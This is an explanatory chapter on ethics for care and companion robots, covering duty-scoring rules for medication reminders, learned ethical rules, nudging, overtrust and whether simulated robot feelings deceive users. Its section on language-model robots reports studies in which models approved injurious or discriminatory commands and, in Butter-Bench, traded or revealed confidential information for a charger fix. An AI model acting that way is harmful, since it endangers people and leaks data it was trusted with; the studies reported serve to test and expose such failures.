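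### A robot that scores its duties

The most fully worked-out proposal for handling conflicts in the moment comes from Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. They started with a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine and has to decide what to do if the patient refuses. Its three duties are to prevent harm, provide benefit and respect the patient's autonomy. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a given case.

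Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give every possible action a score on each duty, positive if the action fulfils the duty and negative if it violates it. In the medicine case, harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1 and benefit from −2 to +2. The robot subtracts the scores for keeping quiet from the scores for notifying an overseer, usually a doctor. It notifies if the differences meet any one of three conditions:

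- The difference for preventing harm is at least 1.
- The difference for benefit is at least 3.
- The difference for harm is at least −1, for benefit at least −3, and for autonomy at least −1.

Anderson and Anderson also score a case in which missing the medicine would hurt the patient. The table below adds a benefit score of 0 for both actions so that the rule can be applied to this case.

| Action | Prevent harm | Provide benefit | Respect autonomy |
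|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | 0 | −2 |

The difference for harm is 2, which meets the first condition. The robot therefore reports the refusal, even though this overrides the patient's wishes by the largest amount the scale allows.

If the medicine would only make her a little more comfortable, notifying might score 0 for harm, +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, and keeping quiet 0, −1 and +1. The differences are then 0, +2 and −2. The first condition fails because no harm is at stake, the second because a difference of 2 in benefit is too small, and the third because notifying would reduce her autonomy too much, so the robot accepts the refusal.

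Dori, by contrast, stops after three prompts and then sends a record to the family and medical staff. Both groups in the Korean study broadly supported this procedure, and it is easy to explain to a user. But Dori would report a missed vitamin pill in the same way as a missed heart tablet, so the Andersons' rule is much better at protecting a user's freedom to refuse when refusing is harmless.

The scores can also change over time. Anderson and Anderson programmed the medicine rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could bring the patient the medicine and email the overseer. The overseer first enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop, with similar figures for the benefit. As time passes without a dose, the score for keeping quiet gets worse, until the rule selects a reminder and eventually a report to the overseer.

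A story about a more capable robot shows the intended result. A resident deep in conversation tells the robot he will take his medicine later, and the robot agrees, because only his comfort is at stake. When it returns, he ignores it. By then a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain, so the robot explains the problem to him and, when he still does not respond, fetches a nurse.

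A later version of the system covers more of the robot's day. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, gave Nao six possible actions, including recharging, warning a patient and notifying someone. They also gave it seven duties, including keeping commitments and preventing long periods of immobility. In their worked example, reminding a patient scores +1 for keeping commitments while every other action scores −1, and the robot gives the reminder. Warning the patient lowers the autonomy score by one point and notifying someone lowers it by two, so the scores favour trying the gentler step first.

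### How the robot learns the rule

A program called GenEth derived the Andersons' three conditions from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. It used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces readable rules from a small number of examples. For each case, an ethicist names the relevant features, scores the two actions and decides which is better. The program then swaps the two actions to create an example of the wrong answer.

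*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns from an ethicist's judgements how to choose between actions when values conflict. The program begins with a rule so loose that it approves every action over every other. It then raises the minimum difference the rule requires between two actions on each value, step by step, until the rule rejects all the wrong answers. If the rule then also rejects a right answer, the program adds another condition to cover it. One example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist decides that the car should not interfere. The program learns only to respect the driver's autonomy. In the second, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason and the ethicist wants the car to take over, so the program adds a condition about staying in lane.

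When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program flags the contradiction, and the ethicist has to either name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. This is one of the method's main strengths, since people seldom notice such inconsistencies in their own judgements.

The Andersons deliberately chose conditions over a weighted sum. They report an earlier formal proof that simple weights cannot represent how the duties relate to one another. In the medicine rule, for example, a one-point difference in preventing harm decides the outcome, however much autonomy is lost.

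A rule learned this way can still give odd results in cases other than those it was learned from, because the program makes each condition only as strict as its examples require. Read literally, the third condition would have the robot notify somebody when doing so brings no benefit and does slightly more harm than keeping quiet, as long as it takes away little autonomy, which presumably no ethicist wanted. The rule is only three lines long, so a critic can at least find the fault by reading it.

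### Whose judgement the cases carry

To test GenEth, the Andersons asked five ethicists the same 28 questions, covering medicine reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and the majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60 per cent of the questions came from the cases used to train it, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent. This is decent evidence that the rules capture what ethicists think about fairly clear cases.

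It does not show that patients agree. Hooker and Kim (2018) explain in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that the Andersons took the correct answers for the medical cases from the work of two biomedical ethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The Andersons defended relying on specialists, writing in 2011 that "ordinary human beings are not likely to be the best judges" of ethical dilemmas. The overseer's estimates of harm and benefit also bring in a doctor's judgement. The patient affects the outcome mainly by refusing. The rule assumes that she is a competent adult, so it was not built for someone with advanced dementia.

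Hooker and Kim object that an intuition is not an argument, even when a professional has it. Experiments have found that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim doubt that ethicists are much less vulnerable than other people. They admit that their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. They also criticise how the system treats autonomy. If a company could benefit ten thousand shareholders by having an innocent manager jailed, a system that adds up benefits would have to give her autonomy a score of about −10,000 to protect her, but only −2 if there were a single shareholder. They argue that her autonomy should not depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

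The Andersons respond to the worry about disagreement by limiting where robots may act. They think that people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another, and that a machine should make no decision where ethicists really disagree. Hooker and Kim answer that doing nothing is also a choice. They are plainly right, since a robot that does nothing because experts disagree about whether to tell Claire still leaves her uninformed that morning.

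Their alternative is to derive rules from consistency, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant. A programmer may build in a rule only if its reasons would still make sense when everyone with the same reasons acted on it. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to avoid being late for a meeting fails this test, because if every driver did so, the city would crack down and drivers could no longer use the siren this way. A rule must also not interfere with a person's coherent plans unless she has given informed consent. If Joan agrees in advance that the robot may call somebody when she refuses her heart tablets twice, a later call would not violate her autonomy. This suits Joan better than a decision by ethicists she has never met, but it requires someone to ask her while she can still decide.

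### Robots that can reason about values

Some researchers want robots to represent values explicitly so that the robots can apply them to situations nobody listed in advance. Dignum and colleagues argue that a care robot should be able to weigh its user's health against her free will, explain its decision in terms of those values, and recognise when it cannot decide and must hand the problem to a person. They also describe two alternatives to having the robot decide alone. People can take part in the decision, or designers can arrange the surroundings so that the dilemma never arises, as factories do. In Joan's case, a locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time would stop her from taking her tablets twice, so the robot would not have to judge whether to argue with her.

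A European project called VALAWAI is developing value-aware robots. In *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme asked 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29, to design one for the home. The volunteers produced 12 designs. When the researchers asked whom the robot should obey if people gave it conflicting orders, nine designs relied on an owner or administrator. Two groups thought the robot should work out the family hierarchy, and two thought it should freeze rather than choose.

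The idea of an administrator is familiar from computers, but in Joan's house the administrator would probably be Claire, who set up the robot and pays the bill. One participant made the better suggestion that the robot ask for reasons. If one person tells it to clear the table and another tells it not to, it can ask why, learn that the second person wants another glass of water, and then decide. Asking would resolve many everyday conflicts, which often come from missing information, but not Joan's disagreement with Claire, because each already knows the other's reasons. The volunteers were also very young, and Abbo and Belpaeme found that people like them had barely considered that a robot's values might differ from their own.

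### Robots run by language models

Many newer robots use a language model instead of a table of duties. The model interprets what people say and, in some designs, also chooses what the robot does next. Its values come from both its training and the robot's manufacturer. The company that develops the model trains it on a huge amount of text, then uses examples and ratings to make it favour some answers over others. The manufacturer usually rents the finished model and adds written instructions, which the model processes along with each conversation. These might specify a warm manner and forbid advice about doses. The manufacturer can also add a set of rules and have the same model or a second one check every proposed action against them before the robot moves.

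Berlinger and colleagues describe ElliQ's published code as guidance for the robot's developers, so a promise in it affects the user only after someone has turned it into training, instructions or ordinary software.

Google DeepMind tried a set of rules in 2024 with AutoRT, a system in which language models proposed tasks for a fleet of robots. Its "robot constitution" began with rules inspired by Asimov's laws and also prohibited tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Such rules are sensible for a robot tidying an office, but a care robot could not do its job if it had to avoid people.

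In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models write and amend the rules. They drew on pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports, then measured how often a model's judgement about what a robot should do matched people's. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 per cent, higher than human-written rules or no rules. Written rules seem to help, but about one judgement in six still differed from people's, and judging a described scene is easier than noticing a danger while moving through a kitchen.

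In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues gave several language models written requests of the kind a robot might receive, some of them harmful. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious injury or break the law. The models agreed to actions such as taking away a person's mobility aid, and they judged people's trustworthiness differently according to disability or ethnic group. No robot carried out these commands, but the study shows that the models would not have been a reliable safeguard. A separate set of rules might have caught some of the harmful commands.

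For *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, connected leading models to a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The tasks included noticing that a person had moved and waiting until he had picked up the butter. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, compared with an average of 95 per cent for people, and social understanding was among the models' main weaknesses. The testers also let the battery run low and offered to fix the charger in return for confidential information from a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, but it was so blurred that the model may not have recognised the contents as confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but revealed where the laptop was.

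Developers have since replaced all these models, and the newer ones may do much better. The laptop trial is still the closest of these tests to Joan's situation, because two aims conflicted while the robot was at work. Most of the other questions had an answer that nearly everyone would accept, such as leaving a disabled person's crutches alone. A model could answer all of those correctly and still tell Claire about every bad night, if its instructions described it as a helpful assistant to the whole family.

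## Ease of use, persuasion and the user's autonomy

Joan could lose control over her day even if a robot obeys every rule her family has agreed on. If its suggestions are pleasant and usually good, she may gradually stop asking whether she wants to follow them. Researchers who measure how willingly people accept robots might well count that as a success.

### What acceptance models measure

A technology acceptance model is a statistical account of why people do or do not take up a new product. The original version, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, is based on how useful people think the product would be to them and how easy they think it is to use. Researchers ask people about both, then test how well the answers predict whether they intend to use the product and whether they actually do.

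Heerink (2010), in *Assessing acceptance of assistive social robots by aging adults*, tested a later version of the model on older people who had met either a robot called iCat or an on-screen character called Annie. The model explained between 37 and 59 per cent of the variation in their intention to use the robot or character. Heerink thought it missed the social side of the encounter, so he added enjoyment, trust, how sociable the robot seems, how well it adapts to changing needs, and how strongly people feel that they are dealing with a social being. The resulting Almere model explained 59 to 79 per cent of the variation in intention and 49 to 59 per cent of the variation in actual use, according to *Assessing acceptance of assistive social agent technology by older adults* (2010).

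Those are good figures for a questionnaire, but the model predicts only use. Heerink measured trust by asking people whether they would trust the robot's advice and whether they would follow it, and he expected more trust to lead to more use. Someone who follows good advice after thinking about it gets the same score as someone who would follow any advice.

The model's treatment of adaptation has a similar gap. Several people, most of them with mild dementia, told Heerink's team that they had no use for a robot because they could still remember a lot. They became willing to try it when the researchers suggested that they could turn off the features they did not need yet, or that the robot could do so itself. Heerink notes that a questionnaire does not have to distinguish between the two, though he thought the difference important enough to investigate separately. The difference is large for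 the user's autonomy, because a robot that adapts itself could turn a woman's reminders back on after she misses an appointment, overriding her decision to turn them off.

None of this is a fault in a tool built to predict use, but a company would be mistaken to present high acceptance as evidence that its users are in charge.

### Three kinds of autonomy

A robot can strengthen a person's autonomy in one respect and weaken it in another, so it is useful to separate three things:

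- **Freedom from interference:** nobody blocks, pressures or keeps interrupting the person.
- **Support for informed choice:** she knows what her options are and what is likely to follow from each.
- **Choice under reduced capacity:** she can no longer make some decisions alone, so others help her to make the ones she can and take over only the rest.

A robot that acts without being asked can reduce its user's freedom from interference. For example, while Joan is reading the newspaper at ten in the morning, the robot might light up and tell her that rain will start at noon, so now would be a good time for a walk. One such interruption reduces her freedom a little, but a dozen a day would reduce it a lot.

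She did not know about the rain, so her choice is now better informed. But the robot suggested a walk rather than a call to Peter, and activities it never suggests may slowly drop out of her week. It would support her choice better by giving the forecast and letting her decide what to do.

The same interruption might be the only way someone with dementia gets a walk, if she seldom starts anything unprompted. A robot that waited for her command would be respecting a freedom she can't use. However, she may agree to whatever a friendly voice proposes, so her "yes" is weaker evidence of what she wants than Joan's. The robot could offer her a choice of two things, and a carer could check whether she seems to enjoy what she picks.

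Children raise a further problem because they are still learning to make decisions. Torras describes a tension between protecting a child's autonomy and promoting it, and cites a question from Noel and Amanda Sharkey about whether a robot should stop a child who is about to run into heavy traffic. It should, but a robot that stepped in at every wobble on a climbing frame would keep the child from learning to judge danger, and she would grow up less able to manage without the robot.

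### Defaults, habits and lost skills

Most people keep the settings a product comes with. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin borrow an example from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observe that many employees fail to join a pension scheme to which their employer would contribute, although joining takes very little effort. If Claire sets up the robot and leaves evening updates switched on, Joan will probably go on sending them without deciding to. Making the set-up easier can make this worse, because when a robot works straight out of the box, the manufacturer has chosen every setting for the user.

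Zhong and Schmiedel warn that nursing-home residents may like having a robot turn on the light, but that the habit of relying on it for such simple tasks could reduce their mental stimulation and gradually erode their autonomy. The worry is plausible, but they didn't measure the effect. People have long handed over tasks to calendars and alarm clocks, and Joan may be glad to stop counting tablets if it leaves her more attention for the crossword. The loss becomes serious if she can't do the task herself when the robot breaks down or Claire stops paying for it.

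Companies may have little reason to prevent this. Torras quotes the researcher Nuria Oliver's claim that technology is designed to be addictive because companies would not make money otherwise. The claim is too sweeping, since a manufacturer that sells a robot once at a fixed price earns nothing extra from constant use. It applies better to a robot on a monthly subscription.

### Following a robot that has just failed

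Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its performance justifies. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment on overtrust, which took place in a mock fire. Researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first entered the wrong room and circled there twice. For others, it stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

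*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* describes a study in which researchers filled a corridor with artificial smoke while volunteers were in a conference room with the door shut. The smoke set off the alarm, and when the volunteers came out, a robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it fail.

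The researchers had expected the opposite, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. Stress and lack of time can completely change how people behave, which is a good reason to doubt their questionnaire answers about how they would treat a robot's advice.

In further trials, people began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and some still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists less alarming explanations that they also considered: the volunteers may have realised that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Any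 of these could account for part of the result. Joan might also be more sceptical in her own kitchen, because she knows the way out and because a lamp-like companion lacks the claim to expertise of a robot built for evacuations.

More recent work suggests that people's trust in a robot can depend on its manner as well as its record. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants first took turns with a robot to search for cubes that would help them decipher a code. They then took a reasoning test, with the robot recommending an answer to each question. The experimenter warned them that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes, and did not tell them which answers were right. The paper concludes in its subtitle that people will trust an attentive robot even if it is wrong. If this holds in the home, designers who make a companion robot more attentive to make it pleasant will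 also make people more likely to believe it, even if it is no more accurate.

### Pressure from robots

People also give way to others when they can see that the others are wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants gave the group's wrong answer about a third of the time. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with robots.

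Sixty adults looked at a line on a screen and said aloud which of three others matched it, in 18 rounds. They answered either alone, after three human actors, or after three Nao robots, which are 58 cm tall and which the experimenter introduced by name. In 12 of the rounds, all three actors or robots gave the same wrong answer. In those rounds, adults who answered after the human actors made significantly more mistakes than those who answered alone, and 83 per cent of their mistakes matched the actors' answer. Adults who answered after the robots did no worse than those who answered alone.

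The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a school in Plymouth, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots did significantly worse than those alone only in the rounds where the robots were wrong, so the robots had not simply distracted them. In those rounds, 74 per cent of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. Each question had two wrong answers, so if the children had been guessing, about half their mistakes would have matched.

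This is fairly good evidence that robots can sway young children on a question with an obvious answer. The study had no group with child actors, so it does not show that robots sway children as much as other children would. Vollmer and colleagues also accept that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. Parents would still have reason to worry if so, because an adult or a company also provides every robot in a child's bedroom.

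The result for adults is less settled. An earlier experiment with four Nao robots also found that adults did not conform, even when the right answer was unclear, but other studies have found that they do. Adults might also take a full-sized robot more seriously than a knee-high one.

Encouragement can influence people even when a group's wrong answer does not. For *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2021), Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues had 180 psychology students, 154 of them women, play a game in which each key press inflated an on-screen balloon and added a penny to a temporary bank. Players could collect the money at any point but lost it if the balloon burst first. A third of the students played alone, a third played beside a Pepper robot that only gave the instructions, and a third played beside a Pepper that also urged them on, with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?", whenever they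 stopped before 50 presses or burst a balloon.

| Compared with students who played alone | Silent robot | Encouraging robot |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses | About the same | 1.23 times as many |
| Burst balloons | About the same | 1.38 times as many |
| Money earned | About the same | 1.20 times as much |

The students took more risks and earned more as a result, which follows from the rules of the game. A balloon was equally likely to burst at any press up to the 128th, so a player who plans to stop after n presses earns on average n × (128 − n) / 128 pence. That is about 23p for 30 presses, 30p for 50, and a maximum of 32p for 64. Most people stop too early, so Pepper's encouragement to keep pressing was in their financial interest.

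The students' behaviour after a burst is more worrying. Those who played alone pressed less on the next balloon, typically by about a fifth, but those with the encouraging robot did not cut back. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that the robot's encouragement overrode what the students had learned from their own losses. But the students with the silent robot did not cut back significantly either, so encouragement can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also had no group that received the same remarks from a person or on a screen, so it is unclear how much the robot's body contributed.

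If Pepper had been selling lottery tickets and the students had followed its urging just as readily, they would have lost money. An autonomous person can take advice, but she needs to notice when it stops working, and we could not tell from good average results whether she does.

The robots in the fire, line and balloon experiments either followed scripts or had a hidden operator, and none of them could answer an objection. A companion robot running on a language model can answer objections and bring up what its user told it last week. The finding that adults resist three small robots reciting wrong answers is therefore not good evidence that they would resist this kind of robot.

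### When steering respects the user

A nudge is a way of presenting choices that steers people towards one option without removing the others. Thaler and Sunstein, who made the term famous in 2008, give the example of cash machines that return the customer's card before handing over the money, so that fewer people leave the card behind. Häyry, Ahola-Launonen and Takala explain that Thaler and Sunstein thought nudges should help people make the choices they would want to make if not for their biases.

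Borenstein and Arkin consider how nudging changes when a robot does it. The robot can cross its arms, tilt its head, come closer or tap someone on the shoulder, and its designers can control this behaviour more exactly than anyone can control another person. Its user could also decide which nudges to allow, so Joan could switch off the robot's sighs, an advantage over human company like Claire's.

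The two main objections to nudging are that manipulating a rational person fails to respect her, even if the motive is kind, and that companies and politicians will abuse any technique that works. The objection about abuse is clearly right, but it counts only against particular users of nudging. The objection about respect is too broad if it covers every influence that people do not consciously think about, because it would then apply to cash machines that return the card before dispensing the money. Hardly anyone minds that design, presumably because everyone who uses it wants to keep their card.

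So much depends on whose goal the nudge serves. If Joan decided to walk every day and asked the robot to remind her, its remark about the dry weather is much like an alarm she set herself. If the goal is Claire's and Joan does not share it, the same remark is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for her own good. If an insurer chose the goal to save money, the remark is not even paternalism, because Joan's good was not the reason for it.

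Paternalism itself comes in degrees. Borenstein and Arkin use the standard distinction between a weak form, which prevents people from harming themselves when they lack information or competence, and a strong form, which overrides a voluntary choice, as a law requiring motorcycle helmets does. If Joan skips her heart tablet because she has mistaken it for a vitamin, the robot can simply tell her what it is. If she knows and still refuses, continued pressure is much harder to defend. (Whether the robot should report the refusal is discussed in "What to do when values conflict".)

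The hard cases are those in which Joan's goals may have changed. On a cold morning in March, she tells the robot to be quiet about walking. She may be feeling briefly lazy and regret it by lunchtime, or she may have decided to give up walking for good. Thaler and Sunstein's test depends on what she would genuinely want, and a manufacturer with a target for daily activity would be tempted to decide that for her. It is safer for the robot to follow her most recent instruction and ask her on a calmer day whether the January goal still stands.

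The means matter too. Borenstein and Arkin contrast encouragement with shows of disappointment, and point out that a robot that keeps asking someone not to smoke may only make him angry, so that he avoids it. Yet a person might choose harsh treatment for himself. Torras's dieter could also set his robot to remind him how ashamed he will feel later. He would have agreed to the shame, which makes it very different from shame that a designer chose because it works. (Influence through affection and guilt is taken up in "Attachment and emotional manipulation".)

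Some nudges are meant to benefit people other than the user. Borenstein and Arkin imagine a robot that taps a parent who is working, to draw attention to a child who has been alone in front of the television for a long time. Another robot checks its owner's diary for free time and suggests volunteering for an adult literacy campaign. They leave open whether designers should build such robots. The child has a real claim on the parent, so the tap is easier to justify than the suggestion to volunteer, though it would still anger many parents.

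*Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019) makes a more attractive, though only theoretical, proposal. Robots would nudge people towards contemplative exercises from Stoic philosophy, which over time would develop their own moral dispositions. Without the Stoicism, a companion could similarly steer Joan towards making more of her own decisions by asking her on Sunday evenings what she wants from the coming week.

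Unlike a cash machine, a robot can also learn which nudges work on which people. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted*, a call for experts to help write a standard, mentions systems that choose whom to nudge, tailor their methods to that person and learn from the results. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, began the project in 2017, and its *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* was still unfinished in August 2026. An earlier description of the project defined nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations", which groups open suggestions with hidden manipulation. Yet if a robot privately learns that a user gives in after the third request and uses that knowledge, she could not have agreed to the method, even if she chose the goal.

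### Friction, consent and refusal

Borenstein and Arkin describe three levels of control over a robot's nudges. Applied to Joan's robot, they might work like this:

| Design | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opt in | No reminders until Joan asks for them | She may never get round to it and miss tablets |
| Opt out | Reminders are on until she stops them | She may feel that the robot is running her day |
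| No way out | She cannot turn off the smoke warning | She loses the choice, even when the warning is wrong |

Asking the user to opt in respects her decisions most, but it requires effort that good design is supposed to save her. It also depends on her understanding what she is agreeing to, which *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues is difficult with social robots. Asking about each goal when it first becomes relevant would be easier to follow than a long form on the first day. ElliQ uses a version of this approach, in which a user must accept a relative's goal before the robot promotes it. Such consent needs renewing, which interrupts the user each time.

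An opt-out default seems reasonable for a reminder that most people want and can stop with a word. It is a poor choice for sending information to relatives, because Joan may not notice it happening. Removing the choice is best kept for dangers to other people, such as a fire in a block of flats.

Deliberate friction means making an action slightly harder so that the user has to think about it. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, participants had to wait for the robot's recommendation before they answered. To encourage people to rely on their own judgement, a designer could reverse the order and have the robot ask Joan what she thinks the letter from the bank means before it offers its own reading. The robot could also say how sure it is. The Georgia Tech researchers wanted to find out how a robot might show people how far to trust it.

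Friction takes time and can be irritating, so it lowers efficiency and satisfaction, which usability tests measure. If the robot asks Joan to confirm twenty things a day, she will learn to say yes without listening. To someone with memory loss, "What do you think?" can feel like a test she is about to fail. In a real fire, a robot that can show the way out should not pause for discussion. Friction is worthwhile where a mistake would be serious and there is time to think, as with money, medicine and messages to the family.

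A simpler measure is to make the robot easy to refuse. If Joan says "not today", the robot drops the subject, does not look disappointed and does not try again ten minutes later. Zarkos (2026), in *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI*, makes a similar argument about chatbots used by young people. He thinks the important question is whether prompts, default settings and controls let them set boundaries and disengage without undue pressure, and he warns that protection becomes paternalistic if adults treat every emotional connection as harmful.

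If a robot is easy to refuse, people will refuse some things that are good for them. Joan will take fewer walks and perhaps fewer tablets, so the robot will seem less effective if the team measures success by walks taken. But the option to refuse need not make a robot less welcome. The people who turned down Heerink's robot changed their minds when they heard they would not be stuck with features they didn't need.

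Teams could measure users' control directly, alongside ease and enjoyment. They could have the robot give volunteers harmless wrong advice, such as the wrong day for collecting the bins, and count how often the volunteers notice the mistake. They could time how long it takes users to stop a reminder permanently. After the robot has been in someone's home for a few months, they could take it away for a weekend, with a carer on call, and see whether the person can still manage the things they used to do for themselves.

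## Whether simulated feelings deceive

People may also follow a robot because it seems to care about them. Designers can make a robot droop when its user leaves and brighten when she comes back, and a robot running on a language model can tell her that it missed her. There is no good evidence that any robot on sale misses anyone. Some philosophers conclude that such a robot deceives its user even while it comforts her. Others compare her to someone who cries at a film while knowing it is fiction.

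### The charge of delusion

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this charge in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), when robot pets were new. His main example was AIBO, a plastic robot dog that Sony advertised as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". He objected to the idea that such machines could be companions for lonely older people, but not to AIBO as a toy.

According to Sparrow, a dog has experiences and needs of its own and is glad when its owner comes home, whereas a robot only imitates gladness. He infers that a person can love a robot as she would love a dog only if she believes, at least subconsciously, that it loves her back. He argues that this belief is false and that people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He calls this a weak duty, since some self-deception is useful, but thinks it applies when an illusion leads someone to spend time and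 energy on a worthless relationship. He considers the user more foolish than immoral. In his view, the makers act unethically if they intend the illusion, and perhaps even if they only foresee it and sell the robot anyway.

Sparrow argues that pleasant feelings are not enough. He imagines connecting bedridden grandparents to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are going to dances and skiing downhill. They would be delighted, but he thinks few people would accept this as an answer to the grandparents' isolation.

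*In The Hands Of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) applies the argument to care for older people. Most people want others to care for them, and do not just want to believe that others do. So a woman who wrongly thinks that a robot cares about her does not have what she wanted, however content she is. Sparrow and Sparrow conclude that robots which make people happy in this way harm them, and that anyone who intends the deception treats those people as objects to manipulate. *Robots in aged care* (Sparrow, 2015) again puts objective welfare ahead of happiness, and describes a future in which robots do all the caring for the very old as a dystopia.

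The distinction between being cared for and feeling cared for is hard to dismiss. If Joan found out that a voice generator had been making Claire's phone calls, having enjoyed them would not console her.

Sparrow's claim about subconscious belief is weaker. Suppose Joan says that she knows the robot is a machine and is fond of it anyway. On Sparrow's view, if her fondness is really like love for a pet, she must hold the false belief without realising it, and it is hard to see how she could prove him wrong. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (Rodogno, 2016) rejects the charge of sentimentality by drawing on the puzzle that readers feel real emotions about characters they know are invented. If grief for a character requires no false belief, fondness for a robot may not require one either. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a robot, unlike a novel, can ask its user every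 morning how she slept.

Sparrow and Sparrow also propose a test that could count against their view. A representative group of older people would question experts at length and then vote for either robots or a realistic alternative, such as more expensive human care. Sparrow and Sparrow expect the group to reject robots in most of the proposed roles. But if the members heard all the facts and still chose robot companions, it would be difficult to call them deluded.

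### Danaher's three types

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that critics confuse several kinds of deception. According to Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of such signals, and when this serves some further purpose of the robot's or of someone else's. The signal may be a statement, a gesture or part of the robot's appearance. He distinguishes three types by what the signal is about:

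- **External state deception** concerns the outside world. A diagnostic robot might mislead a patient about her health to tempt her into unnecessary treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks. A robot might seem to look at its user although it cannot see.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or inner state that the robot has. A robot might turn its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on recording.

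Danaher thinks lies about the outside world raise no special problem, because the rules that apply to human liars should apply to robots too. The robot that says it missed Joan is a case of superficial state deception, which he argues is usually not deception.

Danaher bases this on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. Joan cannot look into Peter's mind to check that he likes her, so she relies on what he says and does. Danaher argues that facts about biology or brains should not overrule that evidence. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave much like anyone else, and nobody dismisses their affection as fake. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, its user is therefore justified in treating the care as genuine, and the signal does not mislead her. Danaher claims that behaviour is the best evidence we have when we decide how to treat others, not that feelings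 are nothing more than behaviour.

The behaviour has to be consistent and complete. A robot that professes affection but acts against its user's interests is inconsistent, and may be a false friend. If a robot shows only some signs of affection, Danaher regards its affection as incomplete rather than false. By that standard ElliQ's affection is very incomplete, since ElliQ can ask about a bad night but cannot hold anyone's hand. Sparrow and Sparrow doubt that a robot could ever supply what is missing. Caring for someone can mean wiping away her tears or crying with her, which they think makes sense only between creatures with the same frailties.

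### Is consistent behaviour enough?

How much a piece of behaviour reveals depends on how likely it would be without the feeling. In terms of probability:

odds of the feeling afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the behaviour with the feeling ÷ chance of the behaviour without it)

Peter would be much less likely to visit Joan every Thursday for years if he did not care about her, so his visits are good evidence that he does. But if a programmer has written "I missed you" into a robot's morning routine, the robot will say it whether or not it feels anything. The words are equally likely either way, so they should not change Joan's mind about whether it does. A hundred more scripted remarks would make the robot's behaviour more complete, but no better as evidence of feeling.

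A language model is harder to judge because nobody wrote its exact words. But its developer trained it on text by people who miss one another, so it would probably say it missed someone even if it felt nothing. Its consistency also depends on the manufacturer, which could make a devoted companion brisk overnight by changing the model's instructions.

Danaher's best reply is that moral caution should lead us to include too many beings rather than too few when we are unsure who deserves our concern. This is a good reason not to torment a robot that might be able to suffer, but a poor reason for Joan to count on the robot's loyalty. Caution on her own behalf would lead her not to trust it like a friend, though she can still treat it kindly.

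Sparrow also faces a difficulty, because he uses much the same argument to defend the emotions of animals. He observes that anyone who doubts a dog's feelings could, by the same reasoning, doubt other people's. Danaher could fairly ask why robots should face a stricter test. The best answer is probably that people share an evolutionary history with dogs, and that no company designed the dog's whine to sell dogs. These differences are a reason to doubt that today's robots have feelings, but they don't prove that no robot ever could. Sparrow accepts that his objection would no longer apply if a robot really had a personality.

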